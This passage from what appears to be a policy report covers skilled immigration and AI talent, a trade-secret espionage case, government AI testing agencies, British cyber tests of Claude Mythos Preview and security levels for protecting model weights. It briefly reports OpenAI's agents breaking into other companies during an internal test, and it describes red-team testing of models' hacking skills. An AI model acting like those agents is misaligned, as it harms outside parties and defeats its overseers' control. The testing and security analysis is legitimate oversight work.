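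The companies in these studies differ in how much one hire matters to them. A start-up that can't hire its key engineer may fail, while a large outsourcing firm that loses one programmer can assign another. The mix of companies getting visas has also changed. According to NFAP, the top seven Indian-based companies, several of them in outsourcing, had 70% fewer new H-1B workers approved in 2025 than in 2015. The older results may therefore understate the effect of a visa today.

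Comparing companies also misses effects that spread beyond them. If an immigrant's idea helps a whole industry, companies that won the lottery and companies that lost it both benefit, so comparing them shows no gain. Giovanni Peri, Kevin Shih and Chad Sparber compared American cities instead, and attributed 30 to 50% of the country's productivity growth between 1990 and 2010 to foreign scientists and engineers. That seems very high for such a small group. Comparing cities can capture spillovers, but it is hard to separate the effect of immigrants from the other reasons technology cities grew.

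When the United States refuses a visa, the employer may hire someone abroad instead of an American. Britta Glennon found in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024) that American multinationals hired about 0.4 people abroad for each visa they were refused, and the most global companies hired about 0.9. Much of the hiring was in China, India and Canada. A tighter quota could therefore move some research to China, which the United States is trying to stay ahead of.

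### Who might lose

Economists disagree even about whether H-1B workers earn less than similar Americans. The Institute for Progress summarizes three recent estimates. Borjas finds that H-1B workers earn 16% less, Jiaxin He and Adam Ozimek correct what they consider errors in his work and get 5% less, and Michael Clemens makes further corrections and gets 6% more. The results depend heavily on which workers are counted as similar.

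Even well-paid immigrants can hold down wages in their own field. John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales estimated that without immigration, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6 to 5.1% more in 2001. Other Americans gained from cheaper technology and higher output. Admitting more skilled immigrants can therefore benefit the country as a whole, but it isn't a no-regret policy for a programmer who loses a job.

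An investment bust would make that conflict worse, but demand for visas would also fall. After the 2008 financial crisis, employers took more than eight months to use up a visa quota they had filled within days the year before. Much of the remaining risk falls on the immigrants. An H-1B worker who loses a job usually has up to 60 days to find another or change status before having to leave. Someone who moved for an AI boom could therefore regret it even if the host country had no reason to regret admitting them.

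Sending countries may lose people whose education they paid for, though the loss isn't always permanent. Khanna and Morales found that the chance of an American job encouraged more Indians to study computing than could ever leave, and that those who stayed or returned helped build India's own software industry. But India is a huge country with many universities. A small country with a handful of AI researchers could lose the people who would have taught the next ones.

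### Where AI researchers come from

MacroPolo, a think tank, tracked where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had studied and worked. Among top researchers in 2022, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. In 2019, 59% had worked in the United States and 11% in China. Conference papers are an imperfect guide because frontier companies now publish less, but the shift toward working in China is clear enough.

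Chinese researchers who settle in the United States mostly stay. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace checked on 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. This suggests that the decline in the American share comes more from researchers who never move to the United States than from those who leave. But the researchers Carnegie tracked had built their careers there before the latest visa changes, so a student finishing a doctorate in 2027 may choose differently.

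China can also produce strong AI teams mainly from researchers who stayed in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had some American experience.

### Spies and suspects

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account. He pasted the material into a notes program and saved it as PDFs to avoid detection. Meanwhile he became chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. A colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China so that he seemed to be at work. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

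The Ding case shows that a single employee can take work that cost a great deal. Recruits from China also raise specific concerns, since Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services and officials can pressure relatives at home. But preventing the theft did not require a general rule against admitting people of a particular nationality. A second job at a competitor, long absences and large transfers of files are warning signs in any employee, and an employer can check for them and limit what each person can copy.

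The United States tried something broader with the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to prosecute Chinese economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* found 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned scientists who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese funding or positions, and several collapsed. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

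The investigations frightened many people who had done nothing wrong. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Many of them may never leave, and frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer. But the same study found that departures had risen after the initiative began.

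Skilled immigrants who leave can legally take their knowledge with them. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military on rockets. In 1950 the government accused him of being a Communist and removed his security clearance. It then kept him under partial house arrest until 1955, when it let him go to China, where he led the missile program. He might have gone home eventually anyway, but he had applied for American citizenship in 1949, which suggests he planned to stay.

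If broad suspicion pushed another ten of Carnegie's 100 researchers to leave for China, it would be justified only if it prevented thefts worth more than those ten people's knowledge and future work. Close checks on the few hundred people who can reach a company's most valuable files would drive far fewer people away.

### Does recruiting a rival's researchers slow it down?

Supporters of recruitment often assume that each researcher who moves is a gain for one side and an equal loss for the other. If a recruit adds 1 unit to American progress and takes 1 from China's, the American lead grows by 2. But if China can replace that person with someone just as good, the lead grows by only 1, all of it because American developers are moving faster. (The units are invented.)

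China has so many graduates that it can probably replace most researchers who leave, though losing a few unusually good ones could hurt it. American developers can use an extra researcher only if they have spare computing power for the experiments. Most recruits are therefore likely to speed up American AI development somewhat and slow China's by a smaller amount. Recruits who work on safety are a partial exception, since better control methods help even if the race speeds up.

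Beijing may also respond. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. An American program that openly aimed to lure talent away from China's AI companies would give the authorities a reason to go further.

As with permits and power supply, admitting workers in all skilled fields is safer on this count than admitting only AI specialists, since a nurse or a power engineer doesn't bring the next frontier model closer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing American AI Leadership* (2025) proposed a "National Security AI Entrepreneur Visa" for founders of AI companies whose products have military uses. The visa might well attract talented people, but Beijing would know its purpose from the name alone.

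But the difference is smaller than it sounds. Under the old random lottery, 71% of winners were in computer and mathematical jobs, according to Penn Wharton, so doubling the H-1B quota would mostly bring in more programmers. Reserving some places for health, construction engineering and manufacturing would do more to reduce the effect on racing, and would also help the chip plants.

In an agreed slowdown, frontier companies would need fewer new researchers, but doctors and factory engineers would be as useful as before. Governments would also need people who could read Chinese technical documents and judge whether China was keeping to the agreement. Scientists who have worked in both countries are the obvious candidates, if suspicion hasn't already driven them out.

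### If AI does the research

Automated research would remove much of the value of admitting human researchers. But until AI can do the whole job, people may become more valuable, because the few tasks it can't do slow down everything else. If AI could write experimental code but not judge which experiments were worth running, a company would pay a lot for good judgment.

The benefit also depends on how soon immigrants can start work. An employer who wins the H-1B lottery in March can usually bring the worker in that October. A student who begins a four-year degree in the fall of 2027 won't graduate until 2031, after very powerful AI would have arrived in the early case. A government preparing for the early case should therefore care most about experienced workers and students who are close to graduating.

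The long-run forecasts are the least certain. The Institute for Progress estimates that H-1B workers arriving over the next decade would pay about $133 billion in federal taxes in that time, assuming their real wages rise by 2% a year. Some of that isn't a net gain, because companies would otherwise have filled some of the jobs with Americans, who also pay tax. If AI replaced programmers, who are the largest group of H-1B workers, their wages could fall instead of rise.

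Even if AI advanced quickly, not all skilled immigrants would become a burden, since they tend to be young and educated, and a software engineer can retrain. Technicians who install chipmaking machines or repair power lines would probably keep their value longest, because they do physical work on site that a language model can't do. A government unsure of the pace of AI therefore has a good reason to admit more of these technicians. But the American immigration system for skilled workers emphasizes degrees and pay, so it mostly selects people who work at a screen.

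## What can a government do with AI experts of its own?

A government needs to hire a few of the AI engineers and researchers its country trains or admits, because otherwise nearly everything it knows about AI will come from the people who sell it. Hiring them is cheap compared with subsidizing a chip factory, and people with opposite forecasts about the pace of AI agree that governments should do it. But experts are useful only if they can examine the models and somebody in power listens to them, and in 2026 the American government often didn't listen.

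### What the experts would do

The best-known job is testing models. Testers give a model tasks, such as breaking into a dummy computer network, and try to get around its safeguards. This takes skill, because a model may fail a task it could have done with more attempts or the right tools.

Experts can also assess companies' safety claims. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers to document how they manage risks and to write a separate report on each model, as Winter and Bullock explain. An official without technical expertise can confirm that a report has arrived but can't judge whether the tests it describes would have caught a danger. Departments that buy AI systems need similar help, since a supplier may demonstrate its product on easy cases. Better purchasing would be useful even if AI never improved again.

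Rules go out of date unless somebody follows the field. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the best models in the world. The final training run for its base version apparently cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier experiments. California would have needed a new law to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock therefore want legislatures to let an agency define which models the rules cover, and that agency would need people who could do it well.

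Finally, when an AI system does damage, someone has to find out what went wrong. Britain's 2026 budget gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

### Three agencies compared

Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as President Trump has told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

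| | British institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British institute's staff | Over 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| Budget | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | About €46.5 million at its launch |
| Pay | Up to about £145,000 in adverts for technical staff | Federal scales, which mostly stop just below $200,000 | EU civil-service scales |
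| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Limited, since its powers mainly cover models on the European market |

Counting the loan, the British institute gets almost six times as much money as CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Without the loan, it gets about eight times as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The United States is home to most of the leading developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

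The EU office has the opposite problem. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break its rules on general-purpose models, but Winter and Bullock say it struggles to hire highly qualified people. They suggest cutting bureaucratic delay and resisting political pressure to recruit proportionally from every member state. Without enough engineers, the office may not know what to ask companies, even though the threat of a large fine gives them good reason to answer.

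### What the British tests of Claude Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The British institute ran its own tests and published the results within about a week.

The testers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a narrow set of skills, and a real attacker has to combine many skills, so the institute also used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In ten attempts, Mythos Preview captured the network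 three times and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes in ten attempts is a small sample, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview could take over a well-guarded bank. The model failed to finish a second simulation of an industrial control system, though the institute reported in May that a newer version had completed both simulations.

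Anthropic had already said that the model was dangerous. But a company may exaggerate a danger if that helps advertise its product, or play it down if it would delay a launch. The institute runs the same tests on models from several companies, so it could say how far ahead of the others this one was.

Anthropic restricted the model before the institute published anything, so the published results can't explain that decision. British ministers drew on those results the same month in an open letter urging business leaders to improve their cyber defenses. The institute's later work helped the companies more directly. Transformer reports that Anthropic's system card for its Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. Neither lists any that CAISI found.

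It is harder to name a decision that the British government would have got wrong without the tests. There is good evidence that the institute produces useful information, but much weaker evidence that this information changes what governments do.

### The argument for "radical optionality"

Winter and Bullock base "radical optionality", their strategy of preparing to regulate without regulating heavily yet, on four premises.

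The first is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, is a real possibility within ten years. They leave defending this claim to others, but it would be hard to rule out because forecasts differ so widely.

They then argue that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or which rules would suit them. They think the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet has held up better than its 1992 law on home audio taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. These examples show how an early rule can miss its target, though two cases are too few to show that early rules usually fail.

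The third premise is that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. The supporting example is that even people who dislike regulation don't want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons freely. The premise is easy to accept because "some oversight" could mean anything from a reporting rule to a government takeover.

Finally, they say a government should start now because it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible laws. If it waits until the danger is obvious, it will be too late to prepare and may regulate badly in a panic.

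That conclusion is reasonable, but Winter and Bullock go further and say that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being a waste of money, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost many times over. As Sarma and colleagues warned, this kind of reasoning can be used to justify almost any amount of spending, so a finance ministry can't use it to choose projects. The more modest conclusion holds without the first premise, since a government has to buy software and investigate accidents whether or not transformative AI is coming.

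### Can a government hire in time?

Britain's experience suggests that a government can build its own AI expertise quickly. The British government set up a task force in mid-2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and published its first test results in May 2024. This took less than a year, much less time than building a power plant or a chip factory, so building this expertise could still help if very powerful AI came within three years.

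The United States has shown how quickly a government can lose its AI experts. The Biden administration had hired more than 200 AI specialists by mid-2024. When the Trump administration began mass dismissals of federal workers in early 2025, many of these specialists were still in their probationary period, the easiest time to dismiss them, and some lost their jobs. In December 2025 the administration started recruiting again, for a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 technologists on two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year.

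CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. It had realized where he had worked, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Since then the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director.

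Pay is a problem too. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wants them to be able to come to the organization for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Bullock (2026) mentions that Meta has offered leading researchers ten-figure packages. A $1 billion package is 100 times CAISI's regular annual budget.

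Short tours bring in people who would never make a career in government. But they take their knowledge with them when they leave, and those who plan to return to an AI company have a reason not to annoy it. Winter and Bullock also suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. An investment bust would put engineers out of work and make them easier to hire, but legislators might then see less need to hire them.

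### A government that can wait may never act

Winter and Bullock discuss the objection that regulators with new powers will use them too eagerly. They can't promise that this won't happen, and they rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. Being too reluctant to use the powers could be just as serious a failure. One reader replied to Bullock that building the option to act is easier than deciding when to use it.

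Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency costs 1 unit and there is a 10% chance of a danger in which timely action would prevent 100 units of harm. If the government is certain to act on the agency's warning, the expected benefit is 10. If there is a 10% chance that it will act, the expected benefit falls to 1 and the agency breaks even. An agency can therefore be worth having under an unreliable government only if it is cheap.

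A legislature can make action more likely by deciding in advance. It could, for example, require any model that can take over a simulated company network unaided to meet a security standard before release. Winter and Bullock include such conditional rules among their proposals. Companies would lobby over the details of the test, but the government would at least have to explain why it was ignoring a result.

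In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that year it also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. It did this with little help from its experts. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, Transformer reports, but the decision came out of a struggle among people the president listens to, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary.

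Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with the country's cyber security agency. Experts without legal powers can therefore still have influence, but it depends on personal relationships that a new government could end.

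A House committee has approved a bill to make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told Kratsios that the right figure is closer to $100 million. A broader draft would also let CAISI license independent auditors. Frontier companies would have to employ one, but wouldn't have to follow its advice.

### When testers depend on the companies they test

Regulatory capture happens when an agency starts to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. AI testers are especially vulnerable because developers give them access voluntarily, so the testers have a reason to stay on good terms with them. If the institute published a harsh report, a company could give it less time with the next model.

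Financial support from OpenAI and Anthropic may also make British officials hesitate to criticize either company. Britain's new biosecurity initiative has £165 million of public funding and will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from the two companies, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The credits cost the companies less than their stated value, and researchers do need the models, but the companies' nominal contribution could still be larger than the government's.

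A legal right of access to companies' models would do more than a ban on hiring from the industry, because a company couldn't withdraw access after a bad report. Governments could also pay for the models they use and publish test results on a fixed schedule. A hiring ban would be a bad solution because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them in the industry. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to work on alignment at OpenAI.

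### When politicians control the experts

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In October it planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. An official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

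Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the administration will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, because a finding that reaches the president quickly is useful to him even if nobody else sees it. The public, foreign governments and companies that need to protect themselves would lose the most if findings were withheld.

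In a similar move, Britain's institute will become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reports. So far, the institute has published its work while staying close to government, which matters more than its formal place within it.

Politicians can also use these experts to try to win an AI race. People who know how to test whether a model can break into networks can also help build one that does it better. The White House says on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that the country is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it. American intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. They have good reasons, since a model's hacking skills matter to national security,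 but they would probably publish less than a civilian agency. An agency whose main job is to keep the country ahead would also be a poor choice to verify an agreed slowdown.

### The Accord, the Force and evaluators inside the companies

On September 29, 2026, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether their systems behave as intended, and to try to stop their AI tools from hacking "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

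The Accord is voluntary. In November ABC News reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. Without some independent expertise, the government would have to trust an auditor's finding that a company had kept its promise, even if the company had chosen the auditor.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. As of October, nothing the government had released gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Clayton, a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has said, "The risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express'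 *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force, under its charter, will consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a duty could be valuable, and it would place very little burden on honest companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the Force has no lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

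The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. It will coordinate cases involving AI and press companies to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. But releasing a dangerous model may not break any law, in which case prosecutors could not punish the company for it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could fill a gap in government testing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during an internal test, so an agency that only examined finished models before release would have come too late. An evaluator inside a company could see how it trains its models and uses them internally.

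Whether this works depends on who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whom they may warn. California's frontier AI law protects only certain company employees, such as those who assess catastrophic risks, so it may not protect an outsider who raises an alarm. A federal whistleblower law could protect outsiders too.

Clayton has suggested finance as a model, because the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out ways to manage risk together with the industry. But finance also shows how close supervision can go wrong. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners inside Goldman Sachs. One of them, Carmen Segarra, said that her superiors dismissed her in 2012 because she refused to change a critical finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts rejected her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded meetings, and in the recordings,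 which became public in 2014, supervisors seemed reluctant to confront the bank. Evaluators of AI companies could come under the same pressure, so they should rotate between companies and report to somebody outside.

### A small budget and a small pool of people

Obernolte has in mind $100 million a year for CAISI, about a sixtieth of the roughly $6 billion yearly premium for American chip factories. PJM's power guarantee could cost $1.38 billion a year at its original size. If government experts saved 2% of the chip premium, the $120 million would more than cover CAISI's budget. People who test AI models can't judge a chip factory's construction costs, but they can help judge forecasts of AI demand, which affect both the chip and power policies.

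An agency of this size would have work in all four cases. It could test models if powerful AI came early, and help departments buy software if progress was slow. After a bust it could shrink without leaving a half-built plant behind. If countries agreed to slow down, its staff would be among the few people able to check whether other countries were complying.

AI experts are scarce, so if CAISI recruits from METR, Apollo Research and the companies' own safety teams, safety work elsewhere loses part of what the government gains. Fist and colleagues count only 50 or so people working on chip verification. A government that hired ten of them and gave them general duties would remove a fifth of the field from research needed for an agreed slowdown. It would do better to train some of its own experts, for instance by teaching experienced security engineers to test AI. Ten times the budget wouldn't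 buy ten times the expertise, so a government should expand such an agency only as fast as it can find good people.

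## How much is it worth to stop the theft of AI models?

Government experts may warn that a new AI model is dangerous, but a warning won't stop a foreign agency or criminal group from using a copy it has already stolen. Protecting models from theft therefore looks like an obvious no-regret policy. Companies have trade secrets to protect whatever the pace of AI, and protection, unlike a new power plant, doesn't increase anyone's AI capacity. How much protection is worth buying depends mainly on how long the thief would otherwise need to get an equally good model.

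### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a model's weights are the most valuable thing to steal. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, or internal design, and the compute to run it. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of compute at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief can then use the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

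A thief may still have too few chips to use a stolen model widely. China's small share of the world's AI chips is easily enough to run one for its hackers or weapons designers. But offering the model to hundreds of millions of customers would tie up chips that Chinese companies need for training their own models.

A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't get the next model, because the weights don't include the training data, the lessons of failed experiments or the people who know what to try next. Some of this know-how is harder to guard than the weights. The weights take up terabytes, while the architecture is simple enough for an engineer to remember, and many employees need to know it. Securing the weights wouldn't have stopped Linwei Ding, who took confidential files about chips and software from Google.

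A model that can do AI research by itself would be much more valuable to a thief, because a thief with enough chips for experiments could use it to build the next model without the original developer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a company that has almost automated its AI research as a primary case for the strongest protection.

### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of security

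RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their money, people and infrastructure, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
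| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, constant monitoring, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

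The top two classes can involve the same states. RAND estimates that a leading state can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a top-priority operation is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A company needs SL5 only if its model is worth that much effort to an attacker.

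The levels are based on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 would be a waste of money if the first group is right, and would add very little protection if the second is. Public evidence can't easily settle this, because most of the largest state operations never become known.

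RAND also warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company may spend heavily on securing its network and still lose a model through a forgotten copy or a bribed employee. Security spending can achieve little until the company closes the last serious gap, so a half-finished SL5 program is a poor investment.

### Where the companies stand

Companies don't publish enough detail for outsiders to grade their security, so any grades are estimates. In a May 2025 talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at broadly SL3, which is enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not states.

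That essay also describes lapses, including one in April 2026, when an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced the model's limited release. Using a model without permission is much less serious than stealing its weights. But under RAND's SL3, suppliers should be as secure as the company itself, so the incident is a reason to doubt that SL3 was fully in place.

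The companies don't promise much more in their published documents. The security standard that Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 covers criminal groups and corporate spies, but not state hackers who specifically target the company. Nevo found in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These were minimum commitments in August 2025, and actual security may have been better.

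The US government is still writing the standards that a stricter rule would need. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of the testing agency CAISI, has published a draft analysis of AI data center security, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft follows a request in the AI Action Plan. The agenda for a July NIST workshop (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the draft for SL5 and a framework from CAISI.

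### What the highest level would take

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it quoted this and gave SL5 as an example of a safeguard that one company may be unable to achieve alone.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from frontier companies, wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It published its first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, in March 2026. Under this plan, companies would prepare now and be able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding they need it. The draft focuses on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, specialised hardware and a system for vetting staff.

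In the draft, a company develops its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The models' weights stay in "enclaves" inside that network. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only approved code, and has a physical limit on how much data can leave it.

If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the enclave's output is limited to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 231 days to copy it. The same connection could carry roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a few hundred researchers but not for a public chatbot. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some called them a very useful defense with little effect on legitimate work, and others called them ineffective and harmful.

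The limit would also make it hard to train one model across several data centers, because the centers have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, staff would have to move anything above the limit between enclaves on encrypted disks, which Thiergart and colleagues admit could make such training infeasible. A developer that couldn't get enough power at one site would then have to choose between a smaller model and weaker security.

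They also doubt that private background checks are good enough, and they list gaps in current AI chips that manufacturers would need years to close. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that AI data centers may move too much data for ordinary security tools to monitor, and that stopping a cluster to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time.

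Nevo, who also led RAND's work on the security levels, expects full-scale SL5 data centers to need tens of billions of dollars and government support. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. If very powerful AI arrives within three years, the task force's schedule would barely be fast enough, and a five-year program would be too slow. Companies could improve on SL3 sooner, for instance by letting fewer employees access the weights.

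### How many months of lead does security keep?

If a rival could download an equally good model next week, stealing one today would gain it a week. The delay before free models catch up therefore roughly measures what a theft is worth.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind the best models of any kind. It compared models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better.

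The word "significantly" matters, because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Other estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ from Epoch's four months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used another index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't practice on, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. That would put Epoch's estimate closer to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight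 models* page gave a lag of six to seven months for hacking skill in October 2026.

These figures start from a model's public release. If a company uses a new model internally for two months before releasing it, a thief who copies it on the first day gains those two months as well.

Suppose a rival has lasting access to a developer's systems and copies every new model as soon as it is finished. Against that rival, the developer's lead in models disappears. Now suppose that better security cuts the chance of this from 60% to 20%. With a four-month lag, the improvement preserves an average of 1.6 months of lead, which is 40% of four. If the new security rules slow the developer's research by 5%, it loses 0.6 months of progress in a year and still comes out a month ahead. (The chances and the slowdown are invented.)

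| Lag without theft | Lead that better security keeps, on average | Research slowdown that cancels the gain in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch's main estimate) | 1.6 months | 13% |
| 7 months (upper figure for hacking skills) | 2.8 months | 23% |
| 24 months (invented, for a world where copying is hard) | 9.6 months | 80% |

The time lost to a slowdown adds up every year, while the lead at risk stays the same. At a four-month lag, even a 5% slowdown would cancel out the 1.6 months at risk in less than three years. This assumes that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the developer's. If the rival mostly learns from published American work, slowing the developer slows the rival too, and the developer loses less of its lead.

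The last row is where strict security is clearly worth having. It matches the four of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds in which catching up is hard. In those worlds, theft would let a rival skip years of work, but without the leader's chips and experienced people, the rival might get only one good model from the theft.

Months are also an imperfect measure of a lead, because the pace of progress can change. If AI began to automate its own development, four months could bring as much progress as two years do now. A short lead can also matter for defense. When Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, they had time to find and repair flaws in their software. A thief with a copy of the model could have attacked those flaws during the same months.

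### When others can copy the model without stealing it

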